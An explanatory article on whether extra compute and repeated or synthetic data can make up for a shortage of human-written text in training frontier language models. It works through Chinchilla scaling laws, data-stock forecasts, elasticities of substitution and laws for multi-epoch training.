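# How far compute and synthetic data can replace real data in training frontier AI models

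## Compute, data and why a shortage is feared

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train the model rather than write its rules by hand. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, and computers change those numbers slightly, example by example, until the predictions become good. Training uses enormous amounts of computing power and data. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and their lead has come mostly from using more of both.

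Computing power for training has multiplied year after year, while the amount of text that people write has grown slowly. Since 2022, researchers have tried to estimate when developers will have used nearly all public text and to work out what would happen then. More computing power might make up for the missing text, or machines might be able to write it. How well either would work has to be measured, and describing the measurements requires some terms.

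### What training consumes

A model's *parameters* are its adjustable numbers. Text reaches the model as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the most widely cited forecast of a text shortage, gives an average of about 0.8 words per English token. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

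For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple rule connects these quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, it takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work backwards from the error and calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

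Models are trained in stages that use different kinds of data. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. In pre-training, the model learns grammar, facts and much else by predicting the next token across a vast body of raw, unlabeled text. Supervised fine-tuning follows, using a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples that pair an input with a good output. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The scores may come from a second model that has learned to grade new answers from people's rankings of earlier ones.

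It may also come from an automatic check, such as tests that a computer program must pass. Developers then have to supply an environment, which consists of problems and a way of marking them, rather than text to imitate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes start-ups that build environments out of existing software systems, and companies that pay professionals to record how they do their work. All of this is data too, but fears of running out mostly concern pre-training, because that is the stage that uses trillions of tokens.

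### The Chinchilla law

Until 2022, developers spent growing compute budgets mainly on bigger models. They followed a 2020 analysis in which Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, three times its size, was trained on 270 billion.

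Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the split between size and data that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. The earlier analysis had used one fixed learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and so undersold data. With the schedule matched to the length of each run, the answer changed: parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to all the results:

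L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text, and it shrinks as the number of tokens, D, grows. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to the uncertainty in choosing among about five and a half equally likely tokens.

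Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25, for a loss near 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty rises to about 0.08, but its data penalty falls to about 0.16, so the predicted loss is near 1.94. Chinchilla also did better in practice, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

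This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Because the best number of training tokens rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and compute is proportional to the product of the two, the best amount of data grows as the square root of compute. Four times the compute therefore calls for twice the text. The same work projects that the best amount of data would be 21 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion.

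The law is now partly of historical interest, and it needs three cautions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed both the fitted constants and their confidence intervals, so the decimals above are only approximate. The runs behind the law also used less than one full pass over their data, so it doesn't cover training on repeated text. Finally, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the 20-to-1 ratio minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards. A small model trained for longer than the rule recommends is cheaper to run. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 used nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule prescribes, and the 70-billion version used about ten times as many. Such "overtraining" requires more text than the Chinchilla law alone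 would suggest.

### Two growth rates

A shortage is feared because the compute spent on pre-training is growing much faster than the supply of web text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite growth of 4× a year in compute and 1.03× a year in text. Over five years, that compounds to about a thousand times as much compute but only 16% more text. Under the square-root rule, that increase in compute would require 32 times as much text.

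Neither figure is exact. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. That figure covers all training, and pre-training compute has not risen with every release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that, by Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor.

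The growth of text is harder to estimate, and 3% is toward the low end of the estimates. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year. The size of Google's index has looked roughly constant for a decade, but the number of internet users grows 2% to 4% a year, and enough old links die each year that a constant index implies a good deal of new writing. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla put the growth of data on the internet at about 7% a year. The choice of rate hardly matters for the comparison. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that raising it from 10% to 20% for a whole decade would add only about as much text as one more year of growth in training sets uses up.

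Those training sets have kept growing fast. Villalobos and colleagues measured growth of 2.4× a year between 2010 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, gives 2.7× a year for recent general-purpose models. Epoch AI's model table lists 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla in 2022, 15 trillion each for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and 30 trillion for Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025. From Chinchilla to Qwen3, that is a 26-fold rise in three years. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 23 trillion for its smaller sister model, and the larger number looks like an estimation error. These figures cover models whose developers disclose the size of their training sets or leave enough clues to estimate it. Many of the strongest commercial models have no published figure.

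### How much text there is

To estimate the stock, Villalobos and colleagues began with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web. They estimated the whole web, including closed platforms and private messages, from the number of internet users and how much each one writes.

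| Stock, before any filtering | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

Most of this text is not worth training on. Web pages repeat one another, and many consist of menus, advertising or machine-generated filler. Villalobos and colleagues used two filtering experiments to estimate how much is usable. In one, keeping a tenth of the original crawl gave the best results, and adding the rest brought no apparent benefit. They concluded that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text can be used without much harm to the model, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens from the indexed web. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens equal between about a fifth and three-quarters of that amount.

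Stricter quality standards leave much less text. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents an openly published model, describes a pipeline that started from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl. Its "best of web" selection of English pages comes to 695 billion words, or under 900 billion tokens. The specialist sources usually thought of as high quality are smaller still: 55 billion words of scientific papers, 12 billion of law, 10.7 billion from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and 3.8 billion of patents. Together they make up about 100 billion tokens, less than a third of one per cent of a training set the size of Qwen3's. *RePro* (2025), which proposes a method for rewriting discarded pages into usable text, calls the scarcity of high-quality text a new bottleneck for scaling.

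Forethought distinguishes three things a developer might lack: quantity, meaning more of the same kind of text; quality, meaning better demonstrations of skills the data already covers; and coverage, meaning knowledge and skills the data lacks entirely. For example, the web holds many finished spreadsheets but very few records of somebody building one. Forecasts of data exhaustion account for quantity and, through filtering, part of quality, but not coverage.

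### When it would run out

Villalobos and colleagues put the "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. To get this figure, they reduced the raw stock to adjust for quality, then multiplied it by two to five because a model can benefit from reading the same text several times. The forecast therefore already includes some repetition, which accounts for a good part of the 300 trillion.

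Comparing this with the growth of training sets gives an 80% chance that developers will be using the full stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Training on the full stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth as much. If training compute grows 5× a year, it would reach the larger figure in just under three years. Overtraining brings the date forward, so that the stock would last until 2027 at five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, and would have run out by 2025 at a hundred times the ratio.

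Such forecasts have changed before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They assumed that good data was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and papers, about 10 trillion tokens in all. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimated supply fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it again.

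Later papers still cite the 2024 count. Epoch AI's own work since then mostly considers more kinds of data. Its study of whether training can keep growing until 2030 adds images, video and audio to text, and estimates a total equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by that year, which is too wide a range to settle much. *AI in 2030* argues that human-written text might run out by then but that data as a whole will not, because synthetic data, produced by a model or another program, can fill the gap.

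### The argument for a limit

Leading developers have taken the possibility seriously since at least 2023, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI at 10%. A gap between supply and demand would do this only if nothing could fill it. Private archives and commissioned text might fill some of it, at a price, but the two remedies that could grow as fast as compute are using more compute to train on existing text and using it to generate new text. Anyone who argues that data will cap progress has to rule out both.

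1. Better models need more data as well as more compute. In the Chinchilla law the loss has a separate penalty for limited text, and the best training set grows with the square root of compute.
2. The supply of human-made data grows slowly. Estimates for public text run from 0% to 10% a year, against a yearly doubling or more in what training would use.
3. More compute spent on the same data cannot make up the difference. Enlarging the model reduces only the penalty for size, and rereading a text yields less each time. In the language of economics, the elasticity of substitution between compute and data is too low.
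4. Machine-made data cannot make up the difference either. A model can write only from what it has already learned, so its output adds volume without adding much that is new.

Therefore, once developers have used all the existing human-made data, adding compute will improve models less and less, and progress in frontier models will slow to the pace at which people produce new data.

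## Complements and substitutes in the scaling laws

The argument for a limit depends on the claim that using more compute on the same text cannot make up for missing text. Economists have a standard measure of how easily one input can replace another, the elasticity of substitution, which can be calculated from the Chinchilla law.

### The elasticity of substitution

A farmer can grow the same amount of wheat on less land by using more fertiliser. Replacing the first hectare takes only a little extra fertiliser, but each further hectare takes more, and on a small enough plot no amount of fertiliser will produce the same harvest. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how quickly this substitution gets harder. Suppose rent doubles relative to the price of fertiliser, and the farmer wants the same harvest as cheaply as possible. Fertiliser per hectare then rises by a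 factor of 2^σ, which is about 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 4 if σ is 2. In general, σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs for each 1% change in their relative price.

Two brands of petrol are *perfect substitutes*, so drivers buy whichever is cheaper, and σ is infinite. Bicycle frames and wheels are used in *fixed proportions*, so extra wheels are useless without extra frames, and σ is zero. Most pairs of inputs lie between these extremes. Economists call them complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1, but even complements can partly replace each other.

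If σ is 1 or more throughout, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other. If σ stays clearly below 1, reaching a given output requires a minimum amount of each input.

### Model size and data

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) treats a developer as a firm with two inputs, parameters and training tokens, and derives σ from the Chinchilla law. It defines a model's quality as 1/(L − E), the reciprocal of the avoidable loss. Any other measure that rises as loss falls would give the same σ, because σ depends only on which combinations of parameters and tokens produce equal loss.

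The derivation starts from the exchange rate between the inputs. One extra parameter lowers the loss by αA/N^(α+1), and one extra token lowers it by βB/D^(β+1). Dividing one by the other gives the number of tokens that an extra parameter can replace with no change in loss. Economists call this the marginal rate of technical substitution (MRTS):

MRTS = αA·D^(β+1) / (βB·N^(α+1))

As a developer cuts tokens and adds parameters, the rate falls, so each further parameter replaces fewer tokens. σ compares how fast the mix of inputs changes with how fast the exchange rate changes, at constant loss:

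σ = (% change in D/N) / (% change in MRTS)

To evaluate this, write x for αA/N^α and y for βB/D^β. A 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by x/100, and a 1% increase in tokens lowers it by y/100. Keeping the loss constant after a 1% cut in tokens therefore takes y/x per cent more parameters. The ratio D/N falls by 1 + y/x per cent, and the MRTS falls by (1 + β) + (1 + α)y/x per cent. Dividing the first expression by the second gives:

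σ = (x + y) / ((1 + β)x + (1 + α)y)

At the compute-optimal point the formula becomes simpler. Compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The split is optimal when that swap no longer changes the loss, which requires x = y. Then:

σ = 2 / (2 + α + β)

The exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.339 and 0.285 before rounding, give the elasticity of substitution of 0.76 that Hao and Merrill report. The re-estimated exponents in *Chinchilla Scaling*, 0.348 and 0.366, give 0.74. Model size and data are therefore moderate complements. If developers paid for parameters and tokens separately, a 10% rise in the relative price of tokens would lead them to use about 7% fewer tokens per parameter. In their analysis of what firms spend, Hao and Merrill replace the Chinchilla law with fixed proportions, which simplifies the algebra but rules out any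 substitution between model size and data.

### From model size to compute

A developer who is short of text wants to know what compute can replace, and compute pays for parameters and tokens together. Substituting C/6D for N turns the law into a relation between loss, compute and data:

L = E + A(6D/C)^α + B/D^β

D now appears in both the data penalty and the size penalty. With compute fixed, training on more tokens lowers the data penalty but leaves less compute for each token, so the model has to be smaller and the size penalty rises. At the compute-optimal point the two effects cancel, and extra data doesn't lower the loss unless compute also rises. For the same reason, losing a little data has almost no effect. With 10% less data, reaching the same loss takes only 0.4% more compute.

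Larger cuts are much more expensive. As D falls, B/D^β grows, and the model has to become big enough to reduce the size penalty by the same amount. But the size penalty cannot fall below zero. Once B/D^β alone equals the whole reducible loss, L − E, even an infinitely large model would only just reach the target, and with less data no model can. For a developer who starts at the compute-optimal point, the floor is at:

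D_min / D = (α / (α + β))^(1/β)

A, B and E have dropped out, so the floor is the same fraction for small models as for large ones. The floor depends heavily on the exponents, and those from *Chinchilla Scaling* are the better choice. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and their fitted formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 they used. With the replication's exponents, rounded to α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, the floor is 0.14, or about a seventh. The following table holds loss constant and starts from a compute-optimal model with 20 tokens per parameter.

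| Data available | Model size needed | Compute needed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1× | 1× | 20 |
| Half | 2.5× | 1.26× | 4 |
| A third | 6.3× | 2.1× | 1.1 |
| A quarter | 18× | 4.4× | 0.28 |
| A fifth | 67× | 13× | 0.06 |
| A sixth | 540× | 90× | 0.006 |
| Less than about a seventh | No size is enough | No amount is enough | – |

The first cuts in data take little extra compute to offset, but later ones take far more. If compute grows fivefold a year, one year's growth would offset the loss of three-quarters of the data, two years' growth four-fifths, and three years' growth five-sixths. No amount of compute growth would offset a much larger loss.

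Gopher, which Chinchilla outperformed, was trained on a little over a fifth as many tokens as Chinchilla. The scaling law predicts that a model trained on that much text would need two to three trillion parameters, roughly ten times Gopher's size, to match Chinchilla.

The same arithmetic shows how much a developer could still gain after running out of new text. With the data fixed and the model growing without limit, the size penalty disappears and the reducible loss falls by about half. If the supply of text had kept up, the same reduction would have taken a 55-fold increase in compute, or about two and a half years of growth at five times a year. According to the law, then, bigger models alone could add only about two and a half years' worth of improvement after the text ran out, however much compute they used.

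Developers who overtrain their models could also manage with less data. Under the replication's constants, a model with about 34 billion parameters could match the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after training on some 650 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, using less than a fifth of the training compute. This extrapolates well beyond the training runs used to fit the law, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But it suggests that developers use some of their text to save on running costs, and could do without that text if they accepted a bigger model.

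The σ between compute and data themselves varies with the amount of data. It is zero at the compute-optimal point, where extra data has no value on its own. It rises to about 0.44 when half the data is removed and approaches 0.74 near the floor.

### How reliable the floor is

The Chinchilla law does not cover repeated text, so under it a developer with a fixed stock of text can use more compute only by enlarging the model. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, but predicting the effect requires a separate law. If repetition or some other method works better than enlarging the model, the table overstates the compute needed to make up for missing data.

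The law's formula gives a σ below 1 for any positive exponents, so no set of training runs fitted to it could have shown that model size and data are substitutes. The runs could only determine how far below 1 σ is. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, make the same observation about a similar law for image recognition, and remark that computer scientists seem to assume implicitly that their inputs are complements.

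Small changes in the exponents change the floor a lot. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives each exponent a standard error of 0.02, and shifting both by that much moves the floor to between a sixth and an eighth. Using exponents from different models changes the floor more. Hao and Merrill list exponents of 0.18 to 0.25 for three model families from 2026. These exponents imply a σ of 0.81 to 0.83 and a floor between an eighteenth and a thirty-sixth. Training on a fifth of the data would then take 2.2 to 2.7 times the compute, rather than 13 times.

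The lower rows of the table also describe models that hardly anyone has trained. With a quarter of the data, the model has only 0.28 training tokens per parameter. The replication left out five of the original runs as outliers, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were far higher than the formula predicts, and it is still unclear why. If huge models normally behave this way when trained on very little text, the true floor is higher than a seventh.

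Many later scaling laws would be even less useful for this purpose. Developers often train all their test models at one ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter. Both penalties then shrink together, so developers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from data. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem gets worse as α and β get closer, and they are usually close. Of 24 published sets of runs, 13 varied the ratio too little to pass their test, though most failed by a modest margin. In experiments with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, laws fitted to runs with more varied ratios made better predictions in 97% of comparisons. The original Chinchilla runs pass the test easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

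*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice on how to split a compute budget still held. This supports the top of the table, where the model is near the optimum, more than the bottom.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the shape of the law itself. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much data it sees. In a set of 404 runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, it did: increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects added up to. Videau and colleagues therefore raised the sum of the two penalties to a power, k:

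L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, the new law is the same as the Chinchilla law. In the 404 runs and in 134 new ones, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. The new law cut the error in predicting models larger than those used for fitting by roughly half or more. The Chinchilla law was least accurate where model size and data were far out of balance, which is the region where the floor lies.

Raising the sum to a power does not change which combinations of size and data are equally good, so the formulas for σ and the floor still apply. Only the fitted exponents differ, and they leave less room for substitution:

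| Training runs | Law | σ at the optimum | Compute needed with half the data | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 earlier runs | Chinchilla | 0.80 | 1.16× | 1/14 |
| 404 earlier runs | With power k | 0.74 | 1.25× | 1/7.7 |
| 134 new runs | Chinchilla | 0.75 | 1.23× | 1/8.1 |
| 134 new runs | With power k | 0.60 | 2.0× | 1/2.7 |

On the original Chinchilla measurements, k is much closer to 1 and the two laws predict about equally well, so the correction may not apply everywhere. Across all these fits, halving the data takes between 1.1 and 2 times the compute, and the floor ranges from a thirty-sixth of the data to more than a third. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that early cuts in data require only modest extra compute, but the position of the floor is not known even roughly.

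All of these calculations hold loss constant, but loss is not the same as economic value. A developer with less data than the floor cannot reach the given loss but may still get a useful model. By the replication's constants, a model of unlimited size trained on a tenth of Chinchilla's data would have a lower loss than Gopher. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A huge model trained on little text might lack rare facts that a smaller model with the same loss learned from more text, and customers might care about the difference.

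### Elasticities estimated elsewhere

Published estimates of σ for data are scarce. The study by Li and colleagues is useful because it treats training steps as an input separate from data, and more steps mean more compute for a model of fixed size. They adapted a pre-trained image-recognition model to new tasks in 80 settings, varying the number of images, the size of the model and the number of classes it had to distinguish. They report a σ between data and training steps of 0.98 for two classes, 0.76 for 100 and 0.67 for 1,000. They conclude that firms can trade data against training time fairly freely on simple tasks, but need more of both on complex ones.

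The 0.98 is probably too high, because the formula in their appendix multiplies by powers of the inputs where the law divides by them. Applying the σ formula derived above to their fitted coefficients gives about 0.88 for two classes and leaves the figure for 1,000 almost unchanged, so the decline is real but smaller. Besides, data was easy to replace on the two-class task mainly because adding more of it helped so little. The fitted exponent on data is 0.02, so ten times as many images would shrink the data penalty by less than 5%. Because this law also adds separate penalties, it too keeps every σ below 1.

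Estimates for another pair of inputs, research compute and researchers' labour, show how much such assumptions matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for this pair in two ways, using figures from the same four AI firms. When compute was measured directly, σ was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When compute was measured in frontier-scale experiments, σ was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that must be used in fixed proportions.

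### An argument from statistics

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) bases the case for a data limit on a general result in statistics rather than on fitted curves. He divides a model's prediction error into bias, which arises when the model is too simple to capture the real pattern, and variance, which arises when it fits random quirks in its training data. Compute allows a more complex model, which reduces bias but increases variance, and only more data brings the variance down again. Kasy concludes that more compute improves a model "only if data is abundant", and he calls the availability of data "the most fundamental constraint" on language models and on machine learning in general.

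Kasy's clearest examples of limited data come from outside language. So many genes interact in most biological processes that reliable prediction would require more genomes than there are living people. Economists studying the US recovery from the 2008 financial crisis have only one case to learn from, and more compute cannot add another.

The argument shows that data can be the binding constraint, but not when. In the genomics example, the shortage is overwhelming. For language models, the table suggests that developers could make up for losing half their text with a modest amount of extra compute, which is hard to reconcile with data being the most fundamental constraint at present. The variance Kasy describes is also mainly a danger when a model trains on the same examples many times, and the Chinchilla runs did not repeat their data.

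Kasy also allows an exception for chess and Go, where programs generated vast numbers of games by playing against themselves, limited only by compute. This exception means that data is a fixed constraint only where compute cannot produce more of it. Kasy does not expect the same approach to remove the constraint for language models. He counts mathematics and coding problems with known solutions among the industry's responses to the shortage, and argues that such responses have brought some improvement but have not removed the limit.

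Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, see data and compute as both complements and substitutes. Frontier models need huge amounts of both, but firms can use compute to generate synthetic data in place of some real data. How readily they can do so, and how this varies between domains and tasks, remains "empirically undetermined". Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that economists should treat data as a separate input alongside capital, labour and technology, but they do not commit to a formula for combining them. Data also has no agreed unit, since engineers count tokens, economists discuss datasets and regulators deal with individual records. Economists usually estimate σ from how firms change their mix of inputs when prices change, but most sales of training data are private, so there is little evidence for making such an estimate for data.

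## Training on the same data more than once

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. The Chinchilla law does not cover this case. Laws that do cover it distinguish *unique tokens*, U, which count each piece of text once, from *total tokens*, D, which count it every time the model trains on it. A model that makes four passes, or epochs, over 500 million unique tokens trains on 2 billion total tokens. Compute is still about 6ND, so a second epoch takes as much compute as the first, however much or little the model gains from it.

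### Effective data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Training for a few epochs on the same data did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model that trained once on 178 billion tokens, with the same compute. Making up for a shortage of that size by enlarging the model instead would take 4.4 times as much compute under the Chinchilla law.

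To predict the effect, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla law with *effective data*, D′, the amount of fresh text that would help the model as much as the repeated text does:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

R is the number of repeats, which is the number of epochs minus one. R\* is a constant for how slowly repeats lose their value, and the fit put it at about 15. Four epochs means three repeats, so:

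D′ = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))) ≈ U × (1 + 15 × 0.181) ≈ 3.7U

Training for four epochs is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much text as the developer has, compared with 4 times if repeated text were as good as new. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much text, and more epochs can never raise this above 16 times.

More recent measurements put the value of repeated data lower. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text with single-epoch runs of the same model on different amounts of fresh text, to find how much fresh text gave the same loss. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. In models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same billion unique tokens, the average value of a repeated token over four epochs fell from 0.81 fresh tokens in the smallest model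 to 0.59 in the largest. Four epochs on the same text were therefore worth one epoch on 2.8 to 3.4 times as much fresh text.

Training four epochs on the same data is equivalent to training once on 2.8 to 3.7 times as much data. Training sets are growing 2.7-fold a year, so this covers 12 to 16 months of growth. The 2028 forecast already includes this gain.

Developers can repeat data more times when they overtrain a model. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs when a model trains on up to 20 total tokens per parameter, but only after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Code is more predictable than prose and can be repeated fewer times. In one set of runs, twelve epochs on web pages still beat a single epoch at every model size, while twelve epochs on code did worse than one. Training on each chunk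 of text many times in a row before moving to the next did far more damage than making repeated full passes over the whole dataset.

### When repetition does harm

The effective-data formula does not account for *overfitting*, which happens when too much repetition makes a model memorise its training text and get worse at predicting new text. D′ rises with every repeat, so the predicted loss can level off but never go up. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise partway through training in their 44-epoch runs, and they acknowledged that their formula left this effect out. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The formula cannot predict that result, because D′ is never less than U.

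Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full and then subtract the damage separately. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with D as total tokens. The last is the overfitting penalty, which grows with R, the number of repeats, and with N/U, the parameters per unique token, because a large model can more easily memorise a small body of text. P is a fitted constant that sets the size of the penalty. With a single epoch, R is zero and so is the penalty.

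They fitted the law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text for up to 16 epochs. The fitted value of P was 0.023. The table below applies their fitted constants to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens.

| Epochs | Loss from limited training text | Loss from overfitting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
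| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The first few repeats help a lot. Loss is lowest at eight or nine epochs, and training for sixteen epochs is no better than training for four, though it takes four times as much compute.

This one-constant penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for effective data. A version with four constants explained 99%. In that version, doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty. The additive penalty also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs better than their formula did. P changed by only 5% on a more strictly filtered collection of text, but strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, cut it by about 70%.

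### More epochs or a bigger model

A scaling law can fit past runs well and still predict the best settings for the next one poorly. Lovelace and colleagues therefore trained, for each budget of text and compute, the combination of model size and epochs with the lowest predicted loss under each of three laws. In this comparison, the Chinchilla law treats repeated tokens as new. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

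| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla law | Effective data | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

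The overfitting penalty led to the best model each time. With the same 500 million tokens (last two rows), a developer who followed either of the older laws would have used twice the compute and got a worse model.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to put slightly more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters. In an appendix, Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflict to the baseline used to fit the 2023 law. That law discounts excess parameters as well as repeated text, because it assumes that a model much too large for its text gains little from the extra capacity. To estimate the two discounts, Muennighoff and colleagues first needed a Chinchilla law for training without repetition, and they took its constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs instead of fitting them to their own.

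The borrowed constants explain only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' 29 single-epoch runs, which repeat no data, while constants fitted to those runs explain 99%. With the borrowed constants, the fit compensated for their errors by discounting parameters steeply, which made large models look wasteful. Using the refitted constants nearly removes that discount, and the same law then favours larger models and fewer epochs.

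One result still supports the older advice. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal model, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss. Their test used 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, hundreds of times the compute in Lovelace and colleagues' tests. The reanalysis shows that the fitted law was unreliable, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model did better.

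The disagreement is partly about how much compute there is relative to text. Chai and Xiong find that, with a fixed stock of text, extra compute is at first best used to increase model size and epochs together. Among the models they trained, loss stops improving at about five or six epochs. Further gains would have to come from much larger models with fewer total tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues' 2.2-billion-parameter model is well within that range, at about 0.7 total tokens per parameter.

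Chai and Xiong also explain why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate less repetition. With the same billion unique tokens for every model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more unique text, it stayed near 4. The harm from repetition depends on N/U, the same ratio that appears in the overfitting penalty. A developer can therefore keep the number of epochs roughly constant by scaling unique text with the model, but the best number falls if the model keeps growing after the text runs out.

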